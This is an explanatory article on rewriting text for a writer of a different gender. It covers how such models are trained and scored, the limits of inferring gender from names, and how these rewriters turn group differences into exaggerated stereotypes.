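# Gender stereotypes in text rewritten for a different writer's gender, and how they are measured

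## What is it to rewrite a text for a writer of another gender?

Gender-conditioned rewriting is the task of rewriting a text as if its writer were a man, a woman or a person of another stated gender. It is a form of text style transfer, in which a model changes one property of a text, such as its politeness or sentiment, and should leave the rest unchanged. In *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018) trained a model on social media posts. One input, labelled "male", was "Gotta say that beard makes you look like a Viking". The model's version for a female writer was "Gotta say that hair makes you look like a Mermaid".

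The sentence is still a teasing compliment on someone's looks, and eight of its ten words are the same, but it is no longer about a beard. A change in what a text is about is a topic shift. A vocabulary shift changes the choice of words but keeps the subject matter. Reddy and Knight (2016), in *Obfuscating Gender in Social Media Writing*, give an example they wrote by hand: "OMG I'm sooooo excited!!!" becomes "dude I'm so stoked", which also means that the writer is excited.

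People build these systems to hide a writer's gender from profiling software, to balance the training data for other language tools, or to give a chatbot a persona.

### What has to stay the same

A rewriter is a function F that takes a text x and a target attribute value ỹ and returns a new text, x̃ = F(x, ỹ). An attribute is a labelled property of a text or its writer, such as gender, age or sentiment. Rewriting differs from writing "as a woman" because the output is based on x, a message that somebody has already written. Subramanian and colleagues require F to keep as much of the original content as possible, defining content as "anything in x which does not depend on the attributes".

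That condition is hard to apply when topic and gender are correlated. If men's posts mention beards more often than women's posts do, the word "beard" statistically depends on the gender label, so by the definition it is not content and can be swapped for "hair". The same holds for any subject that is more common under one label. Reddy and Knight found that the words most strongly associated with each gender in Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses included "corvette", "firearms" and "fairways" for men, and "leggings", "bachelorette" and "mani/pedi" for women. Taken literally, the definition allows a rewriter to change all of them.

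*Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer*, a survey by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), describes two common ways to separate style from content. The linguistic definition counts the manner of expression as style and the meaning as content. The data-driven definition compares two collections of text and counts whatever they share as content and whatever differs, including topic, as style. Most neural systems use the data-driven definition. The Mermaid sentence is a mistake under the linguistic definition but may be a success under the data-driven one. The survey's own classification doesn't separate style and content cleanly either. It lists gender under "style features", with formality and politeness, and puts topic and political slant in a separate group of "content preferences", but the beard rewrite would fit in either group.

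In *Style Transfer Through Back-Translation*, Prabhumoye, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2018) take a middle position. They argue that any style transfer is likely to change literal meaning, as in the pair "My girlfriend loved the desserts" and "My partner liked the desserts", so they ask only that a rewrite keep the original's intent or feeling in its context. Changing "salad" to "chicken" does no harm in a complaint about slow service, but it would matter in an order to the kitchen. This standard is reasonable, but applying it requires deciding what the intent was. When they asked eleven people which of two gender rewrites better preserved the original, the instructions said that changes of food item could be ignored, so judges who followed them could not object if the "female" rewrites repeatedly changed steak to salad.

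### Learning without correct answers

The data-driven definition has a practical cause. The ideal training data, pairs of texts in which a man and a woman each put the same message in their own words, is scarce. Developers usually have non-parallel data, which consists of one set of texts labeled "male" and another labeled "female", with no text in either set that corresponds to a text in the other. A model has to infer from these sets what makes a text male or female. But the people in them were not writing about the same things, and the labels don't show which differences are in phrasing and which are in subject.

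Developers have no correct answers to compare rewrites with, so they rely on automatic scores. One comes from an attribute classifier, a separate model that predicts the writer's gender from the text. A rewrite for a female writer counts as a success on gender if the classifier labels it "female". These predictions are far from certain. Reddy and Knight trained a simple word-counting classifier that agreed with the gender label about 75% of the time on Yelp and 70% on Twitter, where guessing would give 50%.

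The other score measures content preservation, the degree to which a rewrite keeps what the original said. Subramanian and colleagues use self-BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a rewrite shares with its input; an exact copy scores 100. The beard example shows that this score has little to do with subject matter. The standard formula, which combines the matches for runs of one, two, three and four words, gives the Mermaid sentence about 53 and a faithful paraphrase, "Honestly you look like a Viking with that beard", about 46. The formula gives "beard" no extra weight, although that word matters more to the message than "gotta".

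### The writer, the reader and the people mentioned

The beard in the example belongs to the person reading the message, not the writer, and a woman can tell a bearded man that he looks like a Viking. The instruction concerned only the writer, yet the output reads as if it were meant for a different reader, probably a woman.

A text can involve at least three genders. In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) separately label the gender of the writer or speaker, the reader or listener, and the person being discussed. "Hey, John, I'm Jane!" is addressed to a man and spoken by a woman. To test how distinct the three are, they trained a separate classifier for each and tested them on sentences that crowdworkers had rewritten to make a particular gender clear. The classifier for the writer's gender was right 78% of the time on its own task, but only 57%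 of the time on the reader's gender and 47% on the gender of people mentioned. The classifier for people mentioned still reached 68% on the writer's gender. Even so, a tool built to measure one of these genders is unreliable for measuring another.

Rewriting can mix up the writer's gender with the gender of the people mentioned, because an easy way to signal the writer's gender is to change someone else's. Reddy and Knight's program replaced "wife" with "husband" in "My wife and I can't wait to go back", and their classifier's prediction changed from male to female. Both words explicitly state the spouse's gender, but they imply the writer's only by convention, because women have wives too. Reddy and Knight marked the result as only "somewhat" similar in meaning, which seems right because the reviewer now has a different spouse.

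### Where the gender labels come from

Neither Yelp nor Twitter required users to state a gender, so Reddy and Knight inferred it from first names. They looked up each user in the 1990 list of baby names from the US Social Security Administration. If more than 80% of the babies with that name were of one sex, the user got that label. They discarded everyone whose name was more ambiguous or missing from the list. After balancing the two groups they had 432,983 Yelp users and 945,951 Twitter users. Prabhumoye and colleagues reused the Yelp data, and Subramanian and colleagues applied the same kind of lookup to their own set of about 2.7 million Yelp reviews. They did not attempt it for Amazon, where customers seldom use real names. (The social media posts behind the beard example came with a gender already attached.)

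Because the labels come from the list, they share its limits. The list is based on applications for Social Security cards and covers only births in the United States, according to the Social Security Administration's *Background information for popular names*. To protect privacy, it also omits names with fewer than five occurrences, according to the agency's page *Beyond the Top 1000 Names*. Reviewers with rare names, or names that few American parents choose, are therefore left out of the data. Others are given the wrong label. Andrea, for example, is usually a woman's name in the United States but a man's in Italy. Leslie was mostly a boys' name in America in 1900 and mostly a girls' name by 2000, so a list from a single year will mislabel some older people.

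The list also has only two categories. It labels each name with the sex of most American babies given that name, so the label cannot be correct for a non-binary writer. Prabhumoye and colleagues note that gender may be a spectrum and say they treated it as binary because no collection of texts with finer labels existed.

Evidence on how often name-based gender labels are wrong comes mainly from other populations. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, surveyed 19,924 people who had published social science articles and compared their self-reported gender with the guesses of several tools. The most popular tool, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of them. It misjudged women 3.5 times as often as men, and it was wrong for 43% of Chinese women, 13% of Chinese men and every non-binary respondent. Part of the problem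 is that a masculine and a feminine Chinese name can both be written "Zhang Wei" in Latin letters. Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026), in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, found the same pattern using the self-reported gender of 11,999 marathon runners. Genderize.io failed on about 17% of runners from Asia and 2% of those from Europe. These tools use different name records from the American baby list, so the percentages do not apply to the Yelp data, but names can be ambiguous there too.

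A strict cut-off such as the 80% rule makes the remaining labels more accurate by leaving people out. When Sebo and colleagues accepted only guesses with a confidence score of at least 90% from another tool, NamSor, the error rate among the names it labelled fell from 4.8% to 1.1%. But the share of runners with either a wrong label or none rose to 22%. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), a critique of the whole practice, has three trans authors who expect popular tools to be unable to infer their gender from their names.

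Asking writers their gender would be better than inferring it from their names, as *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* acknowledges, but this is impossible for millions of old texts. When comparing averages across a very large collection, a few per cent of random errors mostly just makes the difference between the two groups look smaller. Lockhart and colleagues likewise recommend using name-based estimates for aggregates rather than to label individuals. The uneven errors are more worrying, because "male" and "female" writing then mean writing by people whose names are common and unambiguous in the United States.

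Some researchers also filtered the texts after labelling them. Prabhumoye and colleagues removed neutral sentences such as "thank you", along with any sentence whose likelihood of coming from one gender was below 0.7. Subramanian and colleagues kept only social media posts on which a classifier was sufficiently confident. Both steps make the training text more sharply gendered than what people actually wrote. Reddy and Knight instead removed some strongly gendered text. They dropped reviews of businesses where more than 80% of the reviewers were of one gender, because they considered it "futile" to try to disguise words like "pedicure" or "barber" without distorting the message.

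### Group differences and stereotypes

A statistical difference between groups means that some word or subject turns up more often in texts by women than in texts by men, or the reverse. A stereotype, as meant here, treats an individual as though the group's tendency settled what that person is like or would say. Dinan and colleagues discuss the sentence "I just got back from football practice". Many people would guess that a man said it, since more men than women play football, but they cannot be certain, because women play and coach football too. The guess is reasonable when the speaker is unknown, but it would be a poor reason to delete the football practice from a woman's message.

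Suppose, for illustration, that 30 in every 1,000 reviews by women mention a manicure, and 3 in every 1,000 by men. If there are equal numbers of each, women wrote ten of every eleven reviews that mention a manicure, so the word is an excellent clue for a classifier. Yet 97% of the women's reviews don't mention one. A rewriting model that is scored on whether the classifier labels its text as a woman's can raise its score by adding a manicure. If manicures then appear in a quarter of its "female" rewrites, the gap between its male and female texts is far larger than the gap between real men's and women's reviews. Comparing the two gaps measures this exaggeration.

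Removing the exaggeration would not remove the stereotyping. A model could mention manicures in exactly 3% of its female rewrites and still put them into reviews by people who had never had one. Subramanian and colleagues write that the "signatures of gender" in a body of text can be as harmless as the name Mary or can be outright stereotypes, which they say they do not condone. Their training data had no labels distinguishing the two, so the model could learn either.

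## How much do men's and women's texts differ once the topic is held fixed?

Texts by men and women differ on average, and a program can usually identify a writer's gender given enough of their writing. But most of the individual differences are small, and some disappear when men and women write the same kind of text. The remaining difference that a rewriting model could imitate is often no more than a word or two in every hundred.

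Researchers often express the size of a difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If the scores follow bell curves and d is 0.2, conventionally a small effect, a random text from the group with the higher average will score above a random text from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. A d of 0.5 gives 64%, and a d of 1.0 gives 76%.

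Newman, Groom and colleagues (2008), in *Gender Differences in Language Use*, pooled more than 14,000 text files from 70 studies and counted the words in standard categories. Some differences were in subject. Women used more words about psychological and social processes, and men referred more to the properties of objects and to impersonal matters. Other differences were in phrasing. For example, men used "a" and "the" more often. The two groups differed in 35 categories, but in most of them the effect size (d) was 0.2 or less.

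### Pronouns and determiners in books

Argamon, Koppel and colleagues (2003), in *Gender, Genre, and Writing Style in Formal Written Texts*, compared 604 books and articles from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, with equal numbers by men and women in fiction and in each of eight kinds of non-fiction. They tried to keep subject matter out of the comparison by counting about 1,000 features that have little to do with topic, mainly function words such as "the" and "she" and short sequences of parts of speech. A program using these features identified the writer's gender in documents it had not been trained on about 80% of the time.

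The clearest differences were in pronouns and in determiners, words like "the" and "that" which introduce a noun. In non-fiction, women used 390 pronouns per 10,000 words and men 282. Men used more determiners, 1,247 per 10,000 words compared with 1,152 for women. The published standard errors imply an effect size (d) of about 0.5 for pronouns and 0.7 for determiners in non-fiction, and 0.6 and 1.0 in fiction. These effects are much larger than most of those Newman and colleagues found, but the average document was 42,000 words, long enough for a slight habit to be detectable. In a hundred words of non-fiction, the average gap is about one pronoun.

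Even this apparently stylistic gap partly reflects subject matter. In fiction, women used "she", "her" and related forms 334 times per 10,000 words, and men 154 times. Women also used more personal pronouns overall, excluding "it" (1,133 to 964), but without the "she" group men used slightly more (810 to 799). So the pronoun gap in fiction comes from women writing more about female characters, and a rewriter that imitated it would have to change who the story is about. In non-fiction, "she" and "her" account for only about a quarter of the gap. More than half comes from "I", "you" and their related forms, which a writer can often add or remove without changing the subject.

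The "she" gap doesn't appear in all fiction either. *Shirtless and Dangerous* (Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein, 2016) counted pronouns in 1.8 billion words of amateur stories from the website Wattpad. Male authors used 1.23 male pronouns for every female one, and female authors used 1.25. In the British fiction, the ratios were about 2.0 for men and 0.8 for women. Women on Wattpad were also as likely as men to write negative stereotypes of female characters.

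### Diaries and link lists

The kind of text matters too. Argamon and colleagues found that the features men used more were mostly those more common in non-fiction than in fiction. The correlation was 0.56 for function words and 0.76 for parts of speech. The mix of genres could not have produced the gender gap in their collection, which was balanced, but it easily could in an unbalanced one.

Schler, Koppel, Argamon and Pennebaker reported in 2006 that women's blogs leaned towards what linguists call an "involved" style and men's towards an "informational" one. Involved text has many features of conversation, such as "I", "you", contractions and present-tense verbs, while informational text has many prepositions, adjectives and long words. Herring and Paolillo found the same pattern that year and then separated the blogs by genre, according to *Gender identity and lexical variation in social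 media* (Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen, 2012). Women more often wrote diaries, and men more often wrote "filter" blogs, which link to material elsewhere. Within each genre, men and women did not differ significantly in how often they used words typical of either style.

Men's and women's texts may still differ within a genre, and Argamon and colleagues did find differences within both fiction and non-fiction. But non-fiction categories such as "arts" and "social science" are broad, and men and women may have written different kinds of text within them. This problem would be worse for a rewriting model trained on blogs. The model could learn that women write "I" more often when in fact they keep more diaries, and then turn a man's list of links into a diary entry.

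In a larger blog study that did not separate topic from phrasing, Argamon, Koppel, Pennebaker and Schler (2007) predicted the writer's gender correctly 80.5% of the time, using 19,320 English blogs with 140 million words in total. When they grouped words that tend to occur together, men used the groups related to content more, and women used the groups related to style more.

### Facebook and Twitter

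The words that rewriters tend to swap, from game consoles to husbands, are much easier to find on social media. Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, analysed 15.4 million Facebook updates by about 75,000 volunteers who had stated their gender. Women made up 62% of the group, so always guessing "female" would be right 62% of the time. A program that guessed the writer's gender from 64 ready-made word categories, such as articles, family and anger, was right 78.4% of the time. Another program used 2,000 "topics", clusters of words that software groups together because they tend to occur in the same messages, and was right 87.5% of the time. Combining the topics with individual words and phrases raised accuracy to 91.9%.

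The topic result suggests that what people write about reveals a good deal about their gender, but it does not isolate subject matter, because some of the clusters consisted of internet slang. The most distinctive words also mixed subject matter with style and feeling. "Xbox" (male) is a subject, swear words (male) and heart symbols (female) are closer to style, and "excited" and "love you" (both female) express a feeling that the writer may or may not have.

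Mentions of partners were a strong cue to the writer's gender. Men put "my" before "wife" or "girlfriend" more often than women put it before "husband" or "boyfriend". Women more often wrote "her husband" or "amazing husband", partly because they talked more about other people's partners. As a result, "my husband" was no better a sign of a female writer than "husband" alone. Replacing "my wife" with "my husband", as Reddy and Knight did, therefore doesn't reproduce how women on Facebook wrote about husbands.

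Schwartz and colleagues also showed why long lists of "male" and "female" words can mislead. They repeated their analysis on random samples of different sizes. The number of words and phrases that differed significantly by gender was 0 with 50 people, 7 with 500, 1,489 with 5,000, and 13,152 with 50,000. The number grew because larger samples make smaller differences detectable, not because the men and women in them differed more.

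Bamman and colleagues collected 9.2 million Twitter posts by 14,464 users in the United States and inferred each user's gender from their first name. Their program classified 88% of the users correctly. They sorted the 10,000 most common words into categories, and the table shows how many words per 100 fall into some of these categories. Its last column, calculated from those rates, gives the chance that a random word from a category was written by the gender that uses the category more, assuming men and women wrote equal amounts.

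| Kind of word | Women | Men | Source of a random example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoticons and abbreviations such as "omg" | 4.28 | 2.99 | 59% from women |
| Swear words and other taboo words | 0.47 | 0.69 | 59% from men |
| Names of people, teams, products and so on | 1.94 | 2.51 | 56% from men |
| Numbers | 0.83 | 0.99 | 54% from men |
| Slang spellings such as "luv" | 3.55 | 3.35 | 51% from women |
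| Standard dictionary words | 74.20 | 74.90 | 50% from each |

The largest gap between men's and women's texts is a little over one word in a hundred. The use of names depends mostly on the topic, as does the use of many individual words that differed by gender, such as "iphone" and "lebron" for men and "mom" and "sister" for women. Women also used more exclamation marks, stretched spellings like "yayyy" and the mild oath "darn", which are differences of style.

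Articles and other determiners, which were important in the British books, were not among the gendered words on Twitter. This is only weak evidence against the British result, because Bamman and colleagues compared the share of men and of women who had used each word at all. Nearly everybody uses "the", so their test was unlikely to detect a difference in how often men and women use it.

### Writers who do not fit the pattern

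Bamman and colleagues then took equal numbers of men and women and had a program sort these users into 20 clusters by the words they used, ignoring gender. Of the 17 clusters with at least 100 members, 14 were at least 60% male or 60% female, so vocabulary and gender are clearly related. But several clusters showed the opposite of the averages in the table.

The most female cluster had 1,345 members, 90% of them women. Its typical words included "hubs" (for husband), "recipe" and "fabric". Its members used slang spellings 1.93 times per 100 words, well below the average for men. In another cluster, 71% female, nearly all the typical words were emoticons. Among mostly male clusters, people who wrote about politics swore 0.23 times per 100 words, half the average for women. A "female" setting that adds both recipes and emoticons would combine the habits of two groups of women, and the result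 might not sound like either group.

Mostly female clusters included 1,242 men, and mostly male clusters included 1,052 women, between a fifth and a quarter of the people in those clusters. Women who wrote about sport, politics or technology mentioned names about as often as the men in the same clusters, and much more often than men did on average. Bamman and colleagues concluded that men's greater use of names probably comes from hobbies and jobs that involve many names, not from a general male preference for being explicit. If so, a rewriter has no reason to remove players' names from a woman's post about basketball.

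Audience seems to matter too. On average, women made up 58% of the people the women in the sample regularly exchanged messages with. The figure was 77% for the tenth of women whose language the program scored as most typically female, and 40% for the least typical tenth. Men showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that people adapt their language to their audience. Errors in the name-based labels could produce some of the same correlation, since a woman mislabelled as a man would probably have both "female" language and many female friends. But ambiguous names were rare in this sample, so such errors are unlikely to explain all of it.

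The instruction "write this as a woman" is therefore underspecified for a rewriting model. It refers to an average across women of different ages, interests and circles of friends, and many women write nothing like that average. If the original writer is a man who posts about software, the natural comparison is a woman who posts about software. The cluster whose typical words were "api", "developer" and "plugin" included about 270 such women.

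### Different people, same pictures

Comparing people who write about the same thing holds the topic fixed. Kang, Gangal and Hovy (2019) did this in *(Male, Bachelor) and (Female, Ph.D) have different connotations*, using a dataset called PASTEL. They showed 501 online workers series of five pictures, with a few keywords for each, and asked them to write a sentence about each picture in their own style. The workers also stated their gender, age, education, politics and other details. They wrote 8,310 five-sentence stories, and on average two or three people wrote about each series.

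The researchers chose pictures after a trial with 100 stories. People who received a sentence to rewrite mostly repeated it with a few words changed, which preserved the meaning but left little room for personal style. People who saw only pictures wrote more freely but strayed from the original meaning. As a compromise, the researchers added keywords to each picture.

To predict gender, Kang and colleagues compared men and women of the same age group, education and political leaning. Gender was easier to predict than age or education. The strongest signs of a male writer included adjectives, names, longer sentences and the words "went" and "party". (The paper's text lists pronouns as a male sign, but its table of features lists proper nouns.) Signs of a female writer included common nouns and the words "happy", "just", "day" and "snow". Names for men and "happy" for women match the findings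 from Twitter and Facebook. But "party" and "snow" are topics, so men and women looking at the same pictures still chose partly different things to mention.

One pair of sentences shows how loosely the pictures fixed the content. A woman wrote, "A broken tree stands in the center of a path in the woods." A man turned the same picture into an anecdote about his daily walk, with "I" and "my" in it. Other people who rated a sample of the texts judged that 77% of the stories closely preserved the meaning of the original, but only 45% of the single sentences did. (In this pair, the man is also the one with the supposedly female "involved" style.)

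The gender result also has weaknesses. The comparison used 331 texts by men, and 206 of them came from right-wing men aged 18 to 24 without a degree. Kang and colleagues split the data at random, and each person wrote about 17 stories on average, so one person's texts could appear in both the training data and the test data. A program might therefore have recognised individual writers instead of gender. PASTEL is good evidence that some difference remains when people describe the same scene, but poor evidence of how large it is.

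### Guessing who wrote a text

People can also guess a writer's gender from these cues, though apparently less accurately than computers can. Bamman and colleagues cite work by Burger and others, who linked 184,000 Twitter accounts to blog profiles that stated a gender. Their program predicted gender more accurately than human raters did.

Readers can guess a writer's gender wrongly when they give one cue too much weight. Argamon and colleagues compare the openings of two articles from the same linguistics journal, one starting with "The main aim of this article" and the other with "My aim in this article". They suggest that a reader might already guess, correctly, that a man wrote the first and a woman the second. But they chose the passages to illustrate their findings. In non-fiction generally, the median rate of "I", "my" and similar words was 31 per 10,000 words for women and 19 for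 men. Both rates are so low that one "my" in an opening sentence is weak evidence of the writer's gender.

Guessing from a single swear word on Twitter that the writer is a man would be wrong about 41% of the time, according to the rates in the table. Emoticons are a little less reliable, because which gender uses them more can change with the setting. Schwartz and colleagues mention a study of 100 teenage bloggers in which boys used more emoticons than girls, the opposite of what larger studies have found.

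Cues become strong when they add up over a long text. In the British collection, 59 documents had both a low rate of "the" and a high rate of "she", and women had written 57 of them. An eighty-word restaurant review seldom contains that much evidence.

### What a faithful rewriter could change

On this evidence, a rewriter could reasonably adjust punctuation, emoticons, abbreviations, playful spellings and the strength of swear words. It could also change "The main aim" to "My aim" where the writer's role is already clear. It should not change the people, products, teams, relatives and hobbies in the text, even though these are among the best clues to gender. Emotion words need care. "Happy" and "excited" may be more common in women's texts, but adding them to a lukewarm review changes the opinion it expresses.

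The compliment about the beard and the Viking could become "omg that beard makes you look like a Viking", which keeps the mention of the beard and uses an abbreviation that is more common among women. Even this edit makes sense only in casual writing, and plenty of women would never write "omg". A few of the intended writer's earlier messages would be a better guide than a gender label.

The edits should also be few. To move 100 words of Twitter text from the male average to the female one, a rewriter would add about one emoticon or abbreviation. For many short texts, the most faithful rewrite is an exact copy. Kang and colleagues' experiments offer some indirect support. They trained models to rewrite sentences for a writer of a given gender, age, education and so on, then compared the output with what such a person had actually written. Models trained on matching texts did better than those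 trained on non-parallel data, but on two measures of word overlap, the unchanged original was closer to the real person's sentence than any model's output.

A rewriter that kept to these limits would often not change an attribute classifier's prediction, because the classifier relies heavily on subject matter. Those rewrites would count as failures under the usual automatic score for gender.

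## How does a model learn to swap a writer's gender?

Between 2016 and 2018, researchers built gender rewriters in three main ways. One program replaced single words. Another system translated a sentence into French and back into English, using a component trained on one gender's reviews for the second step. The model behind the Mermaid sentence was trained to rewrite real posts and then restore the originals. None had paired texts to learn from, and subject matter enters each method at a particular step.

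### Replacing one word at a time

The program that Reddy and Knight built in 2016 goes through a text word by word, after the user has chosen a target gender. For each word w, it calculates how strongly the word is associated with a gender g:

nPMI(w, g) = log[ P(w, g) / (P(w) · P(g)) ] / (−log P(w, g))

Assoc(w, female) = nPMI(w, female) − nPMI(w, male)

P(w, g) is the probability that the word and the gender occur together. The fraction inside the first logarithm compares this with the probability expected by chance, and a positive association means that the word is more typical of women. The formula puts subject matter and punctuation on the same scale. In the earlier made-up case (manicures in 30 of every 1,000 reviews by women and 3 of every 1,000 by men), "manicure" scores about 0.40, counting by review. An exclamation mark that appears in 300 of the women's reviews and 200 of the men's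 scores about 0.19.

If a word's association with the target gender is negative, the program looks for a replacement. A candidate must be more typical of the target gender, and its similarity to the original word must exceed a threshold, τ. The program measures similarity with word vectors, which are lists of numbers calculated so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. Reddy and Knight computed them from 2.2 million Yelp reviews and 280 million tweets, using grammatical relations as the context. When they used the five nearest words as the context, the closest matches for "eating" were "eat" and "stomachs", which can't replace it in a sentence. With grammatical relations, the matches were "devouring" and "consuming". From the candidates that pass, the program picks the one that best fits the original word and the two words on either side. If no candidate passes, the program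 keeps the original word.

This measure of similarity reflects topic as well as meaning. People order, eat and complain about both burgers and paninis, so the two words have similar vectors although they name different foods, and the program replaced one with the other. "Wife" and "husband" have similar vectors for the same reason. Reddy and Knight considered using a dictionary of paraphrases, which would have preserved meaning better, but it lacked many of the misspellings and slang words that best predict gender on social media.

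A higher τ leads to fewer and safer changes. At their preferred setting of 0.8, most nouns that carried the topic stayed in place, judging by an informal look at the output. They still consider it a major shortcoming that the program doesn't distinguish words essential to the message from stylistic ones, and they suggest restricting it to adjectives, adverbs and punctuation. Working word by word also limits how much the program can change the content. It can turn one food into another, but it cannot add a manicure to a review that has no similar word to replace. Neural models can make such additions because they rewrite the whole sentence.

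### Translating into French and back

A neural rewriter usually has an encoder, which turns a sentence into vectors, and a decoder, which writes a sentence from them. Ideally the vectors hold the content and the decoder supplies the style. In *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017) explained that to learn this without paired sentences, a model needs two collections of text that have "the same distribution of content" and differ only in style. They tested their model on sentiment, simple ciphers and scrambled word order. A cipher can easily meet the condition, because it disguises the words without changing what people write about. Men's and women's reviews differ in content as well as style, so they do not meet it.

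In Shen and colleagues' model, a second network called a discriminator is trained to distinguish rewrites from real texts in the target style, while the rewriter is trained to make them indistinguishable. If men and women write about different subjects, this training can change a review's subject as well as its style. Suppose that the rewriter turns 1,000 men's reviews into "female" ones without changing their subjects. Three of them will mention a manicure, compared with 30 in 1,000 real reviews by women, and the discriminator can use this difference to help identify rewrites. To remove this clue, the rewriter has to add manicures to 27 more reviews.

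Prabhumoye and colleagues trained that model on gender as a baseline and proposed another method, which works as follows:

1. An ordinary translation system turns the English sentence into French.
2. The encoder of a French-to-English system turns the French sentence into vectors, z.
3. One of two decoders, a "male" one and a "female" one, writes an English sentence from z.
4. During training, a gender classifier reads the decoder's sentence, and its error serves as feedback to the decoder.

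They chose translation because Rabinovich and others had found that it obscures traits of the author while keeping the meaning. But Reddy and Knight mention an experiment by Brennan and others in which translating English into German or Japanese and back did not fool programs that identify individual authors.

Each decoder learns by minimising a combined loss, a number that is larger the worse its output is:

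L = L_recon + λ_c · L_class, with λ_c = 15

The reconstruction loss, L_recon, is −log p(x | z), which is high when the decoder gives the original sentence x a low probability. The classifier loss, L_class, is −log q(g | x̂), where q is the classifier's probability that the decoder's sentence x̂ has the decoder's gender g. Prabhumoye and colleagues describe the two terms as competing, with the first favoring meaning and the second favoring style. The terms are on different scales, so the weight of 15 on the classifier loss does not make gender fifteen times as important.

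Translating a sentence into French should not change its topic, since "my wife" simply becomes "ma femme". Topic affects the model through the classifier loss, which depends on every word in the sentence, including those that name the topic. The classifier also received two extra inputs for each word, showing whether it was on a list of words that men or women used disproportionately often. A list made by comparing frequencies can include topic words such as "husband" as well as stylistic ones such as "yummy".

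The reconstruction loss does little to preserve the content of a man's sentence, because the "female" decoder is trained to rebuild women's sentences from their French versions. The loss doesn't measure whether a detail in a man's sentence, such as "steak", is kept. When the decoder later receives a man's sentence, it is likely to fill in anything unclear in z with what women's reviews usually contain.

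The filter made this worse by keeping only sentences with at least a 0.7 likelihood of coming from one gender, the only cut-off Prabhumoye and colleagues tried. With equal numbers of men and women, a likelihood of 0.7 requires evidence at least 2.3 times as common in one gender's writing as in the other's. At the rates Bamman and colleagues found on Twitter, an emoticon or abbreviation is only about 1.4 times as common in women's posts as in men's. If such cues are independent, a sentence needs three of them to pass. In the made-up review data, "manicure" is ten times as common among women, so one mention is enough.

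The filter therefore favours sentences whose topic reveals the writer's gender, and it discards sentences that men and women phrase only slightly differently. Sentences with playful spellings or words like "hubby" can also pass, so not every remaining sentence is about a gendered topic. But the 2.67 million sentences used to train the decoders were the most stereotyped part of what people had written, so a decoder that imitated them perfectly would exaggerate how differently men and women write.

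### Trying to remove gender from the encoding

Many neural rewriters of the time relied on a stricter separation of style and content, known as disentanglement. The encoder was supposed to produce vectors from which the attribute could not be recovered, and the decoder would then add the new attribute. The usual technique was adversarial training, in which a discriminator learns to predict the attribute from the vectors while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail.

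Subramanian and colleagues tested whether this works, using sentiment as the attribute. They trained encoders, varying how much weight training gave to defeating the discriminator. Then they trained a new classifier, with the same design as the discriminator, on each finished encoder's vectors.

| Weight on defeating the discriminator | Discriminator's accuracy | Fresh classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
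| 0 | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.03 | 61.2% | 93.5% |
| 1 | 52.8% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 85.2% |

At a weight of 0.03, the discriminator was right only 61% of the time, but the fresh classifier recovered the sentiment 93.5% of the time, almost as often as with no adversarial training. The sentiment information was therefore still present, and the discriminator was failing to detect it.

Information about a writer's gender can also remain after adversarial training, even when the discriminator can no longer detect it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user. The tweets came from 436 people, and annotators had determined each person's gender from names and photographs. Without adversarial training, a separate classifier could recover the writer's gender from the network's vectors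 60.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With adversarial training, the discriminator's accuracy fell to about chance, but the separate classifier still reached 58.5%. Larger discriminators, more weight on the adversarial objective and groups of several discriminators helped somewhat, but none removed all the information about gender.

Elazar and Goldberg's network did not rewrite text, and single tweets contain little evidence of gender. Even a network trained directly to predict gender was right only 67.7% of the time. Their result is still a reason to doubt that a rewriter's encoding is neutral just because a discriminator could not predict gender from it.

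Removing every trace of the writer's gender would have been worse for a gender rewriter than failing to, because the encoder would also have removed some of the text's content. The word "beard", for example, is a clue to the writer's gender, so the encoder would have had to remove it and the decoder would have had to invent another subject.

### Learning from its own rewrites

Subramanian and colleagues concluded that disentanglement was unnecessary, and left it out. Their model's encoder, e, may keep information about the writer's gender, as long as the decoder, d, can overwrite it. For a text x with attribute y, they minimise the sum over the training texts of two terms:

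L = λ_AE · [−log p_d(x | e(x_c), y)] + λ_BT · [−log p_d(x | e(d(e(x), ỹ)), y)]

The first term trains the model to repair damaged text. A program deletes some words from x and moves others to produce x_c, and the model has to restore x from x_c and y. If the missing word is "beard", knowing that the post is labelled "male" helps the model guess it. The model therefore lowers its loss by using gender as a clue to the topic, which is one way it learns to link the two.

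The second term is called back-translation, although it involves no other language. The model rewrites a man's post for a randomly chosen attribute value ỹ, say "female". It is then given its own rewrite with the label "male" and trained to reproduce the original post. This approximates paired data, with an artificial text as the input and a real one as the target.

Early in training, the rewrites lose most of the original's content. Subramanian and colleagues point out that the requested attribute is then the only useful information the decoder has, so the decoder learns to use it. The decoder also learns to predict a post's topic from the writer's gender. Later the rewrites retain more, but the loss still measures only whether the model can recover the original, not whether the rewrite is faithful to it. A model that always changes "beard" to "hair" for women and "hair" to "beard" for men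 can recover the original perfectly. The loss does penalise swaps that destroy information. If beards, moustaches and bald heads all became hair, the model would have no way to determine which one to restore.

During the first 300,000 training steps, λ_AE falls steadily from 1 to 0, while λ_BT stays at 1. After that, the model trains only on the round trip. Unlike Prabhumoye and colleagues' loss, this one has no classifier term. Classifiers instead filter the social media posts for examples they classify confidently and help choose among finished models.

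The model receives the requested gender as an attribute embedding, a learned vector of 512 numbers. Each value, such as "male" or "female", has its own vector, and the model averages the vectors when several attributes are set at once. The resulting vector replaces the start-of-sentence symbol that a decoder normally receives, so it can influence every word that follows.

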